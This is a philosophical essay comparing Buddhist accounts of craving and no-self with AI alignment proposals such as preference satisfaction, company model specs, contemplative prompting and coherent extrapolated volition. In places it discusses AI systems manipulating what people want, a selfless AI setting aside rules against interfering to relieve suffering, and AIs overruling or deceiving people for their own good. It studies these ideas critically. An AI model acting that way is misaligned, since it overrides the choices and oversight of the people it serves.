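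The description of people as utility maximizers is less vulnerable to the no-self argument. A Buddhist can agree that people pursue what they crave, and even that craving makes them predictable. But she would object to using one utility function for a whole life, since Parfit's Russian has different preferences at twenty-five and fifty.

The Buddhist arguments hardly affect the claim that rational agents maximize expected utility. A bodhisattva could accept it and count only freedom from dukkha as utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the claim for other reasons, including that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Under that theory, the bodhisattva and an addict can therefore be equally rational.

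They propose instead that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do. The advantage is that people could agree on many such standards without agreeing about well-being. A Buddhist and a preference theorist could both say that a good assistant does not encourage a customer's gambling, though they would find it harder to agree on whether it should encourage her ambition.

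### What AI companies ask of their models

Leading AI companies now publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these documents no longer focus only on satisfying preferences. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's guidance, based on five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, avoiding causing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and showing care.

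OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation and describes it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it, which is close to satisfying their preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That can conflict with what a user wants at the moment, as when a student asks for a finished essay. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. A good accountant shows this kind of care, which requires much less than a bodhisattva's compassion.

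Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the company's final authority on the character it wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who needs a piece of code may not want to learn to program.

Reflective endorsement is still a preference, similar to Harsanyi's true preferences. A leper who has no hope of a cure would, on reflection, endorse using the embers. Flourishing is a more demanding standard, because something can be bad for a person's flourishing even if she would endorse it. But the word doesn't specify what flourishing is, and a Buddhist monk and an ambitious lawyer would define it differently.

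It is also unclear how much these documents affect the way AI systems behave in practice. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and criticizes many of its new examples for having obvious answers. A difficult case would be a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening, has thought about it carefully and says he is content. He wants to continue and endorses doing so on reflection, and only a view about what is good for him could count against it.

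### Three ways to satisfy one person

Companies that want to satisfy preferences also have to decide how to count them. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong wants, six of which are met. System A meets three more. System B removes the four unmet wants, perhaps with a drug, and changes nothing else. System C gives her twenty new wants that are easy to satisfy, and satisfies them all.

| | Wants | Met | Share met | Unmet | Original wants met |
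|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 10 | 6 | 60% | 4 | 6 |
| System A | 10 | 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| System B | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| System C | 30 | 26 | 87% | 4 | 6 |

A designer who aimed to satisfy the largest share of wants, or to leave the fewest frustrated, would choose B. A designer who aimed to satisfy the largest number of wants would choose C. Only someone loyal to the wants she started with would choose A.

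Most people would choose A. B would satisfy a prisoner by removing his wish to be free. C is like Parfit's pleasureless drug, which creates desires in order to satisfy them. A preference theorist can say that we should ask the woman before any system changes her, and that she would rank A first. But the theorist then needs a reason to consult her as she is now rather than as she will be.

If she is asked afterwards, her answer depends on which system she got. After A, her wants are the same and she still ranks A first. After C, she has 30 wants. C has met 26 of them, while A would have met nine and B six, so she is glad she got C. After B, she has only six wants, and all three systems would have left those satisfied, so she has no preference among the systems. Since A and C both produce someone who approves of what was done to her, her later approval cannot be enough to justify it.

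If there were a permanent self, we might say that only the original wants were really hers. Without one, we need some other reason to prefer A. Korsgaard's account supplies one, because B and C impose changes on the woman that she does not bring about herself. She might reasonably take up chess and acquire 20 new wants related to it. C is wrong because the system chose the wants for her, and did so because they were easy to satisfy.

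### Why a Buddhist need not choose B

A Buddhist has several reasons to reject System B, even though ending frustration by ending desire can look Buddhist. The woman still craves the six things she has. They will not last, and she sees herself as their lasting owner, so she remains subject to the suffering of change and to conditioned suffering. Because the source of her craving remains, she will probably soon want four more things.

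The four unmet wants may also include some that a Buddhist would keep. Suppose she wants a promotion, wants her neighbour to be humiliated, wants the factory upstream to stop poisoning the river, and wants her sick daughter to get well. Payutto would count the wish for her daughter's health as chanda, or wholesome desire, at least as far as she wants it for her daughter's sake. B removes this wish along with the spite towards the neighbour, because both are unmet, but she does not become wise by ceasing to care whether her daughter recovers.

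Insight would change how she wants things, and counting her wants would not detect this. A hypothetical System D teaches her to meditate until she no longer craves anything, but she keeps all ten wants in the milder form that some experienced meditators describe. She still works for her daughter's recovery and hopes for the promotion, but she does not cling to either. Six of her ten wants are met, so D's row in the table would match the row for no system. If the stricter meditators are right and many of her wants disappear as she gains insight, D's row might match B's. So we can't use these numbers to distinguish awakening from doing nothing, or from taking a drug that removes inconvenient desires.

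A defender of B might propose a better drug, which removes craving completely and permanently. According to the Buddha, craving depends on the illusion of self, so the drug would have to end that illusion too. If it did, and the person who took it kept her compassion and understanding, a Buddhist would have little reason to object to the result, but might object to giving anyone the drug without their agreement. This drug would resemble D much more than B.

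A machine built to minimize frustrated wants would also do best by making sure that nobody was left, since a world with nobody in it contains no frustrated wants. A Buddhist who values the experience of freedom from dukkha can reject that goal for the same reason she rejects the empty world.

B would also be convenient for people in power. An employer who could remove his workers' desire for higher pay could keep them content without paying them more. The Buddha's story of the wheel-turning monarch counts against this use of his teaching, because in it he blames the kingdom's thefts on the king's failure to give to the poor, not on how much the poor wanted.

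### Preferences that change

AI researchers have begun to study systems that change what people want. The standard mathematical model of a machine's decisions, the Markov decision process, has a fixed reward function, which gives a value to each step from one state of the world to the next. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) replaces it with a set of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently values. The machine's actions can change θ, and a step that is good under one θ can be bad under another. The woman's different rankings of A, B and C before and after each system are a simple example.

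Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods can systematically give a machine an incentive to influence people in questionable ways. If a machine is rewarded more when people are satisfied and can make them easier to satisfy, changing them may take less effort than helping them. They compare eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases and find that each may either allow undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious to be practical. For example, a rule against ever changing anyone's wants would exclude B and C, but it would also stop a machine from teaching the woman to play chess.

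In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that alignment should be about governing how preferences change. They argue that preferences have several layers: immediate urges, practical goals, long-term commitments, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. The commitments include preferences about which of a person's motives should win, such as an addict's wish to stop. All these layers change with age, with hunger and stress, and with what people do. After a difficult choice, for instance, people often come to place more value on the option they chose and less on the one they rejected.

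Even asking people what they want can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. So a machine cannot simply ask the woman which future she would endorse, because its wording will partly shape her answer.

This account is much closer to Buddhist psychology than preferentism is. In both, wants arise from changing conditions, and a person has no fixed set of true preferences for a machine to discover. Kanwal and Tran also accept that deliberately shaping preferences is sometimes legitimate. Aristotle thought that moral education should train desire, and public health officials try to make people want to smoke less.

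They propose that changes in someone's values should be coherent, well informed and free from manipulation, that she should endorse them on reflection, and that they should leave her better able to act. System B would not meet these conditions if it acted without her knowledge, but an offer to teach her meditation could.

But Kanwal and Tran's conditions mostly concern how preferences change, not what people come to prefer. A banker who reflects carefully and becomes more ambitious every year could meet them, and so could a monk who gives up his possessions. A preference theorist will approve of this. A Buddhist will think the banker is getting worse, but she can still accept the conditions as limits on what a machine may do to him.

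### Care and the bodhisattva vow

Some researchers want to use Buddhist ideas in the design of AI. Thomas Doctor and his colleagues proposed in 2022 that care drives intelligence. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues describe this idea using a "light cone", the range of things a being is concerned about. An AI that tries to relieve a wider range of suffering has to understand more of the world, so its light cone grows. A bodhisattva vows to free all sentient beings, which is the widest concern possible. On this view, making a machine more compassionate also makes it more intelligent.

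Caring for more beings plausibly requires understanding more about them, but someone can understand them without caring about them. A swindler with a million victims, for example, learns what they hope for and fear in order to rob them.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest giving AI systems four principles. Mindfulness means the system monitors its own processes for biases and harmful goals. Emptiness means treating every goal and belief as provisional. Non-duality means not treating self and other as strictly separate, and boundless care means impartial concern for the flourishing of all beings. They expect a system with these principles to be less likely to seek power, because it would have no lasting self to protect and no rivals to defeat. Developers could build the principles into a system's structure, write them into a constitution, or reward a model for reasoning in line with them.

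So far they have tried only adding instructions to a model's prompts. They took 100 potentially harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model answered each request once without added instructions and once with each of six sets of instructions. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 59.4 without instructions and 74.7 with instructions covering all four principles, a difference of nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.96). Boundless care alone scored 71.6, non-duality 71.3 and mindfulness 69.4. Emptiness alone scored 64.7, which was not significantly better than no instructions.

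These scores measure more than safety. Harmfulness made up 20% of the grade, while wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance together made up 40%. The instructions included being compassionate and admitting uncertainty, which the grader also rewarded, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. In one request, a man wanted psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving him. Without instructions, the model refused and gave him sensible advice about talking to her honestly. With all four principles, it also refused, but wrote more warmly about his fear and about how grasping increases suffering. The difference was more than tone in another case, where the model without instructions gave some advice on damaging a person's reputation and the model with the four principles gave none.

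The improvement may also not come from Buddhist ideas. One set of instructions asked the model to consider its biases, possible harms, ethical considerations and the limits of its knowledge before answering. Only a reminder to hold its objectives lightly was distinctively Buddhist, yet the model scored 68.9 with these instructions, almost the same as with the mindfulness instructions. Much of the benefit may come from telling a model to reflect before it answers. Laukkonen and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and warn that companies might describe an AI as "mindful" merely for branding.

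Even if the method worked perfectly, it would make the AI selfless without settling what is good for the people it serves. A selfless machine would gain nothing from choosing A, B, C or D for the woman with ten wants, but it would still have to know which was best for her. Metzinger's imagined superintelligence, which also had no selfish aims, gave priority to reducing suffering and concluded that no more people should be born. The instructions for boundless care similarly make the relief of suffering the model's "foundational criterion". Under those for emptiness, the model is to treat its directives as guidelines, not fixed imperatives. A machine that took both seriously might treat a rule against interfering in people's lives as a guideline, and set it aside whenever it thought doing so would relieve suffering.

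### Can compassion be programmed?

The psychologist M. J. Crockett doubts that anyone could build such a machine. In the December 2026 essay *What AI Can’t Know*, Crockett argues that compassion cannot be programmed, because ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, and people cultivate it "warm hand to warm hand". Crockett describes lying in the grass with their Zen teacher, Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and says nobody can do this with a chatbot. Buddhist teachers often answer questions about goodness with more questions or riddles. Crockett found it freeing to stop believing in perfect right answers, which programmers who want to give a machine the right moral code are still looking for.

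AI companies take the possibility seriously. According to Crockett, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written to the Dalai Lama for advice, and Anthropic consults Buddhist scholars about training Claude.

Crockett makes a related criticism of how psychologists measure moral qualities. *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports a talk in which Crockett discussed online experiments that give people $10 and ask whether they want to share it with a stranger. Crockett said that these experiments capture only a narrow sliver of human generosity. Scoring a written answer for empathetic tone likewise captures only a small part of empathy.

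Laukkonen and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that a machine might behave like a wise being without experiencing anything. Such behavior would be enough for many purposes. A painkiller relieves pain without feeling compassion, and the patient has no reason to complain. Buddhists also cannot object that a machine has no self, since they think compassionate people have none either.

However, Śāntideva's argument gives Crockett some support. It starts from each person's knowledge of how hard her own suffering is to bear. A machine that has never suffered would not have this knowledge. It could copy what compassionate people have said and done, but it would have less to guide it in a situation that none of them had faced.

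In practice, it is hard to recognize which desires to encourage. A shopkeeper cannot tell why a man buys running shoes, but a teacher who has known him for years may be able to, and may also know when to say nothing. A machine might learn to do the same from long experience with him, and Crockett has not shown that it couldn't. But a system that learns only from his choices cannot tell why he made them, so its designers would do better to let it help him run than to let it decide what he should want from running.

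## What would extrapolated volition produce if the Buddhist view were true?

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a very powerful AI should look beyond people's actual choices and work out what everyone on Earth would want if they knew more, thought better and had more of the character they wish they had. The AI would then act on whatever they would agree on. If Buddhists are right about craving, people might agree to give up much of what they now ask for. But the AI would probably reach that result only if it imagined people going through something like years of meditation, and it is far from clear that the AI should imagine this.

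### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

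It is much harder to say what Fred would want a powerful AI to do. Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Today's Fred might not recognize any of the people he could become. Still, some of his present wishes apply. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

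Yudkowsky wants the AI to ask what people would wish for if they "knew more", "thought faster", were "more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". Fred would know more if someone opened the boxes. If someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thought faster, he would see the simpler plan that would otherwise take him another week to find. The last condition is included because what people come to want depends partly on living and arguing with one another.

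The clause about the people we wish we were goes well beyond the example of Fred's boxes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Harsanyi also excluded malicious preferences, but he did so on moral grounds, whereas Yudkowsky excludes this one because Fred himself would reject it.

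The AI uses three measures to judge how far to trust its predictions. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation; at a medium distance, he would need a long education before the result seemed obvious; and at a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

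The AI then looks for coherent wishes, meaning those that many people would share and few would strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. In a comment quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep people's options open elsewhere.

He offered all this as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for asking what people would want. The answer might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. He also thought that a world run by extrapolated volition would be a "Nice Place to Live", but he soon decided that he had confused this idea with the initial dynamic. He called the essay "already obsolete" and left the confusion in the published version. He did not give up the proposal, though some readers have concluded that he did.

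Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky helped to write, describes extrapolated volition as the ideal goal for a superintelligence whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it such a complicated goal. It says their first superintelligence should do some limited task instead. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky added that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it, even after long deliberation. Some AI researchers still defend extrapolated volition as a goal that people could agree on before anyone knows the result. Critics reply that what a person would come to want may depend so much on the order of her experiences that there is no single answer.

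### A singer who wants lasting fame

Suppose a singer wants people to know her name a thousand years from now, and asks a powerful AI to arrange it. The Buddha would probably have called her wish a craving for existence, because she wants to be somebody and remain so. Before granting the wish, the AI asks what she would want under Yudkowsky's four conditions.

If insight ends craving, each condition of the extrapolation weakens the singer's wish to be famous. Her added knowledge would include ordinary facts, such as that the public has forgotten nearly every singer of past centuries and that she will not be there to enjoy being remembered. She would also see that her name refers to a changing series of events, with no lasting owner who could keep the fame. With more time to think, she would notice that each success has pleased her for a few weeks and then made her want a bigger one. She already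 wishes she were less envious, so the person she wishes she were would not need to be more famous than other singers. If she had grown up farther with people who had lost the same craving, nobody around her would care much about celebrities. She would still have chanda, wanting to sing well and to do her listeners some good with her songs. The AI would help her with that and would not try to make her famous.

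If insight does not end craving, the same conditions may leave her wish intact. She accepts that she has no permanent self but still wants fame, much as the Tibetan monastics still feared death. With more thought, she finds a better plan, such as writing a song that children will learn at school. The person she wishes she were may be less envious but more ambitious, since she admires composers who gave up everything for their work. By growing up farther with other people, she learns that they want to be remembered too, and that they cannot all be the most famous. They might agree on an archive that preserves everyone's songs. The AI would build it, and she would get some of the fame she asked for.

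### When knowledge removes the want

Fred wants the diamond both before and after he learns where it is, so we can say that he really wants box B. Defenders of informed preferences often use cases like this, in which a deeper want survives. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. If she knew, she would give up this marriage, but she would presumably still want a happy one. But if insight ends craving, the singer's wish for fame disappears altogether, so the AI has not found a better way to give her what she wanted.

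A Buddhist can reply that some ordinary mistakes are like this. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a man called Alfred who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness, and he would have no reason to regret the change. The singer may be in a similar position, because the lasting self whose fame she wants does not exist either.

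But the comparison works only if the singer's wish to be remembered depends on a lasting self. Alfred's wish is pointless because the robot cannot be happy. People can remember a conventional person, as they remember Mozart, whether or not selves exist. If that is all the singer wants, she has made no factual mistake, so learning that she has no self gives her no reason to stop wanting it. To argue that extrapolation would remove such wishes, a Buddhist must also claim that seeing directly that there is no self ends craving.

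If extrapolation ended craving in everyone, awakened people would still have compassion, so the AI would find a widely shared wish to end dukkha. That wish alone would not determine whether the AI should teach people to meditate or, like Metzinger's imagined superintelligence, end human births. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might instead turn out to want nothing, in which case he would rather the AI shut down safely than invent an answer.

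Yudkowsky gives a wish more weight when the person holds it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. An awakened person's wishes are calm but very settled, while cravings are strong but often muddled. King Mandhātu grew bored with each heaven once he had it, much like the man who wants a banana only when he doesn't have one. An AI that discounted muddled wishes would discount some cravings even in people who never became Buddhists. It would not discount every craving, because some people who become famous keep enjoying their fame.

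### How far away is awakening?

Yudkowsky thought that people's distant future selves should find it easier to prevent something than to demand it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this would be a poor reason for an AI to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason for it to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

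The authority of awakened selves would then depend on how distant they are from present selves. The singer may already agree that envy makes her miserable, so that part of the change is only a short distance away. She might need years of practice before it seemed obvious that being forgotten does not matter. She may be unable to comprehend a mind with no sense of "I".

Carlsmith imagines a far stranger adviser, a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. It cannot explain their appeal to him beyond saying that they are a bit like happiness, and it thinks they are probably not conscious. Carlsmith wonders whether to trust it or to choose a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see for himself. The Buddha is a less alarming adviser because he used ordinary language, and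 many unawakened people understood his advice well enough to try it. But an ordinary person may find Sāriputta's happiness without feeling as puzzling as Carlsmith finds the patterns of light.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, people's very distant awakened selves could warn them but would have little power to command them. These selves might stop an AI from giving everyone endless new cravings or from making the singer's fame impossible to undo, but they could not make it send her to a monastery. Buddhists could accept this, since they think people have to practise for themselves.

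The difference between preventing and demanding is not always clear, however. "Let no more people be born" sounds like a warning, but it would decide the whole future of humanity. Under Yudkowsky's more precise rule, a warning needs less agreement when it rules out a smaller part of the possible future. A ban on births would rule out nearly every future, so nearly everyone would have to agree to it. Nearly everyone would also have to agree to a ban on everything that feeds craving, which would include many careers and love affairs.

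But when Yudkowsky separated the starting procedure from the Nice Place to Live, he put these rules in the Nice Place to Live and said they might not belong in the starting procedure. If enough people's extrapolated selves were awakened, they could have much more power without these rules than his cheesecake example suggests.

### Whose volition is it?

Fred is clearly the same person after he looks into the boxes. It is less clear that the singer would be the same person after awakening, and if there is no self, no deeper fact settles whether she is. Like Parfit's young Russian, she might regard a version of herself who had lost her present ideals as someone else.

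Carlsmith doubts that identity matters here. Even if the being with the galaxy-sized brain is not him, some form of psychological continuity between them might be enough. If authority rests on such connections, as Parfit's view suggests, extrapolation still has meaning under the doctrine of no-self, but the authority of an extrapolated self becomes a matter of degree. Yudkowsky's idea of distance does not measure how strong these connections are. The singer might fully understand why her sister became a nun and still feel that a version of herself who did the same would have almost nothing in common with her.

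Even strong connections may not give an extrapolated self authority. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati criticizes informed-preference theories. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that the versions she has in mind require a person to understand her situation and the lives open to her imaginatively as well as intellectually. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that the judgements of a fully informed self lack authority for that person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, one of Rosati's complaints is that these theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with those motives and may be asking what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that we can count her ideals among her motives.

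Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were similarly bases the awakened self's authority on what a person endorses now, so it does not require a self that lasts through the change. If a singer is ashamed of her vanity, her own ideal gives her awakened self some authority. The awakened self is more like a stranger offering advice to a singer who is proud of her ambition. A strict Buddhist might object that wishing to be a better person can itself be a craving to become somebody. But by Ānanda's argument, the first singer's wish to be free of vanity could end once she fulfilled it.

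### Would humanity agree?

About 500 million of the world's eight billion people are Buddhists, and they disagree about rebirth and about whether to seek their own liberation or everyone's. Even an AI that extrapolated only Buddhists' volition might have trouble finding one future they all wanted.

Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to shrink, because they rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. If there is no soul, Christians and Muslims who knew more would learn this and change their hopes for the future. Traditional Buddhists would have to change theirs if there is no rebirth. He also thinks that the wishes of people who hate each other cancel out because they want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

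An AI that acted only on shared wishes would leave much competitive craving unsatisfied, even if nobody ever became awakened, and Buddhists would welcome this. If several singers each want to be the most famous, their cravings conflict, whereas people's wishes for others to be free from suffering reinforce each other. But many cravings do not compete. Nearly everyone might want delicious food, lasting youth and constant entertainment, and a powerful AI could provide all of these at once. The result would resemble the Buddhist heavens, whose gods are too absorbed in pleasure to practise.

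A questioner suggested to Yudkowsky that the best vision of the future might belong to a rare few. He replied that an AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgements of wisdom. If the programmers picked the wise by their own criteria, they would be taking over the world by proxy. So nobody could give awakened teachers extra votes at the start, although extrapolated humanity might later choose to. A Buddhist minority with strong and settled wishes could block some futures that others wanted only weakly, but it could not steer everyone towards awakening.

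Where people still disagreed, the AI would hold back. In Arbital's example, people all want to avoid being killed by an AI that makes paperclips, but they want different pizza toppings. A friendly AI should prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings. If humanity stayed divided about craving, the AI would treat awakening much like the choice of a topping. It would keep people safe and let the singer choose between a career and a monastery. This is close to the ideal Buddhist society that Baker describes, except that the AI would have no more reason to encourage monks than to encourage celebrities.

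### Buddhism as a prediction

Yudkowsky argues that if the reasoning behind a doctrine is so clear that anyone with an open mind would accept it, extrapolated people will accept it too, and the AI will act accordingly. His example is the Pnakotic Manuscripts, an imaginary text from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He tells anyone who wants them to guide the AI that "you're covered" if they really are the source of all goodness. By this argument, a Buddhist who expects that people would come to accept the four noble truths does not need to write them into the program.

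She also has a reason to prefer this to writing them in. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and give it their own values, so it pursues glorious deaths in battle forever. They would have done better to have it find out what they would want if they knew more and had considered more arguments. The singer's wish for lasting fame is similar to the Greek wish for glory. Buddhists should welcome a procedure that does not make such wishes permanent, though they would have to accept that it does not make their own doctrines permanent either.

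But suppose the AI follows the procedure correctly and finds that well-informed people still want fame. According to Arbital, the theory of ethics behind the proposal holds that asking what is right means asking what one would want under roughly these conditions. On this theory, the singer would be right to pursue fame. A Buddhist would say that the procedure had failed to give people insight. She can accept extrapolated wishes as evidence of what is good, or as a fair way of deciding what an AI should do, but not as what makes something good. However, if she attributes every unwelcome result to a lack of insight, her prediction becomes untestable.

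### Is meditation a way of knowing more?

Buddhists do not expect facts alone to end craving, because the everyday sense of "I" that Candrakīrti describes can survive any argument. An AI that only added facts to its model of the singer might therefore not change her wish for fame. Yudkowsky's extrapolation includes more than new knowledge. He also imagines having someone think for a year and seeing what she believes after growing up for fifty years. But the singer would become a very different woman after fifty years in a monastery than after fifty years in the music business, and his four conditions do not determine which of the two the AI should consult.

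In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why descriptions may not be enough. Some experiences teach people things they could not learn any other way, and some also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is becoming a vampire. Everyone who has become one says it is wonderful, but nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and the vampires' enthusiasm is partly a result of the change. Awakening, as Buddhists describe it, would be transformative in both ways. The singer cannot fully judge awakening beforehand, and by the time she can, she no longer has the wish she was trying to judge.

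An AI might try to solve this by having a model of the singer experience every life open to her. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that this would not work. If the adviser lives the lives in sequence and remembers them all, she cannot experience fame as the singer would, because the singer has no memories of being a nun. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she may have judged the lives differently at different times, and it is unclear how to combine those judgements. An awakened adviser might remember that applause once thrilled her but no longer be able to feel why it mattered.

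Sobel sets a very high standard, and some philosophers, including Fumagalli in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, still defend informed-preference theories. People compare jobs and cities without knowing every possible life from the inside. Similarly, an AI could infer that almost any informed singer would avoid a dishonest manager. It would have more trouble with the choice between fame and freedom from craving, because the answer may depend on which experiences the adviser had and in what order.

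### Idealization or conversion?

Carlsmith considers how to tell insight from brainwashing. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would change her too. She may well regard it as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would say it had given her insight. A long meditation retreat might make the singer less egoistic, and her manager would call that brainwashing while her fellow meditators would call it insight.

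Her approval afterwards would not settle the matter, since the new egoist also approves of the novel. Carlsmith notes that a very wide variety of procedures could produce people who endorse the procedure they went through. The cured leper's approval seems more trustworthy, but largely because we already agree that leprosy is a disease.

Another possible test is whether a method of persuasion would have worked for any message. If a speaker could convince people of anything, his success is poor evidence for what he says. Meditation does not clearly pass this test. Hindus who meditate may report finding a true self, and Sufis may report closeness to God, so practitioners seem to interpret their experiences through their tradition's teachings. A Buddhist could answer that people in all these traditions become less attached to fame and possessions. That would give the AI some reason to regard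 the loss of craving as insight, but less reason to think it was insight into no-self. Carlsmith also warns that the test may rule out too much. It would count against people's attachment to their home town, for example, because they grow attached to whatever home town they happen to have.

Someone still has to decide whether the AI's model should include the practice. If the programmers decide, they settle a question that Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity. If the singer decides as she is now, she may refuse because she craves fame. If an idealized version of her decides, the programmers must first choose how to idealize her, and the nun and the star would each recommend her own way of life. Carlsmith finds similar problems whether we choose an idealization by an independent standard, by a person's actual attitudes or by her idealized ones.

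Yudkowsky would start from the person's present judgement and proceed in steps. An AI can ask what she would call wise if she knew more, and then ask that slightly wiser version of her the same question, but it cannot begin by asking what she would call wise if she were wiser. He also wants the AI to count only the parts of her mind that she would want counted. For the singer, the AI might first ask whether she would try meditating for ten minutes a day, and then whether, after a year of this, she would go on a retreat.

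This seems the best method available, because she would choose each change. But a series of attractive steps can lead almost anywhere, as the readers of the novel discovered. An anxious singer may try meditation and end up awakened, but if her first hit had come a week earlier, she might never have started. In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition would then have a large spread, and the AI should leave awakening open to her without choosing it for her.

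Carlsmith concludes that a hypothetical self has authority over a person only if she gives it that authority. She can consult her possible selves as advisers, but she still has to choose which to trust, and that choice partly creates who she is. A Buddhist can agree that the singer has no finished self for an AI to discover, but would warn her against trying to create one, because the wish to become somebody is what made her want lasting fame.

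## If preferences are not the measure of the good, may people be overruled?

Suppose an AI knows that lasting fame will do the singer no good. It does not follow that the AI may stop her from pursuing it. Even if satisfying her cravings doesn't make her life good, her choices may still be evidence of what would, and she may have the authority to make them either way. Someone who wanted to overrule her for Buddhist reasons would need an argument like this:

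1. Getting what she craves will not make the singer's life good.
2. Someone else knows better than she does what would.
3. Overruling her would bring it about.
4. She has no right to refuse.
5. Therefore that person may overrule her.

The case against craving supports only the first premise. Buddhist literature is divided on the others. In some stories a wise person tricks people, or even kills a man, for their own good. In other texts the Buddha says he can only show people the way.

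### The burning house

Mahāyāna Buddhists use the term *skilful means* (*upāya*) for the ability to adapt one's words and actions to the people one wants to free. The most famous example is a parable in Wisdom Library's *The Lotus Sutra*. A rich old man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He is strong enough to carry them, but the only door is narrow and he is afraid some of them will fall and burn. He shouts at them to run, but they don't know what a fire is, so they go on playing. Then he calls out that he has carts for them outside, drawn by sheep, deer and oxen, and they rush out. When they ask for the carts, he gives each child a much finer one, covered in jewels and drawn by a white ox.

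The Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father deceived his children. Śāriputra says that he did not, because they escaped and received marvellous toys. He adds that even if the father had given them nothing, he would not have deceived them, since he was trying to save them. But a good motive can justify deceiving someone, and it is still deception. A doctor who tells a frightened patient that an injection contains only vitamins deceives him, even if the lie saves his life.

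The Buddha then compares himself to the father and all sentient beings to the children. He had taught his followers to aim at different goals, such as becoming an arhat, although he meant to lead them all to become buddhas. The parable therefore justifies misleading even an accomplished monk like Śāriputra, who had believed that he had attained nirvana and is overjoyed to learn that he had not.

The Lotus Sutra's parable of the burning house does not justify force. The children leave the house on their own, and the Buddha points out that their father was strong enough to carry them out but did not. He says that he too has great powers but does not rely on them, because people caught up in suffering could not understand his wisdom that way.

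The parable also depends on the father being right. People accept a parent tricking a child out of a fire because everyone agrees that fire is dangerous. But Buddhists and preference theorists disagree about whether an ordinary life of work, love and ambition is like a burning house.

### The ship's captain

*On the auspiciousness of compassionate violence* (Jenkins, 2011) discusses a much harsher story from the *Upāyakauśalya Sūtra*. In a past life, the Buddha is the captain of a ship carrying five hundred merchants, all of them bodhisattvas. He knows that a thief on board intends to kill them. If he tells the merchants, they will kill the thief and suffer for it in later lives. If he does nothing, the thief will commit mass murder and spend aeons in hell. The captain decides to take the consequences on himself. He stabs the thief to death, and the thief goes to a heaven.

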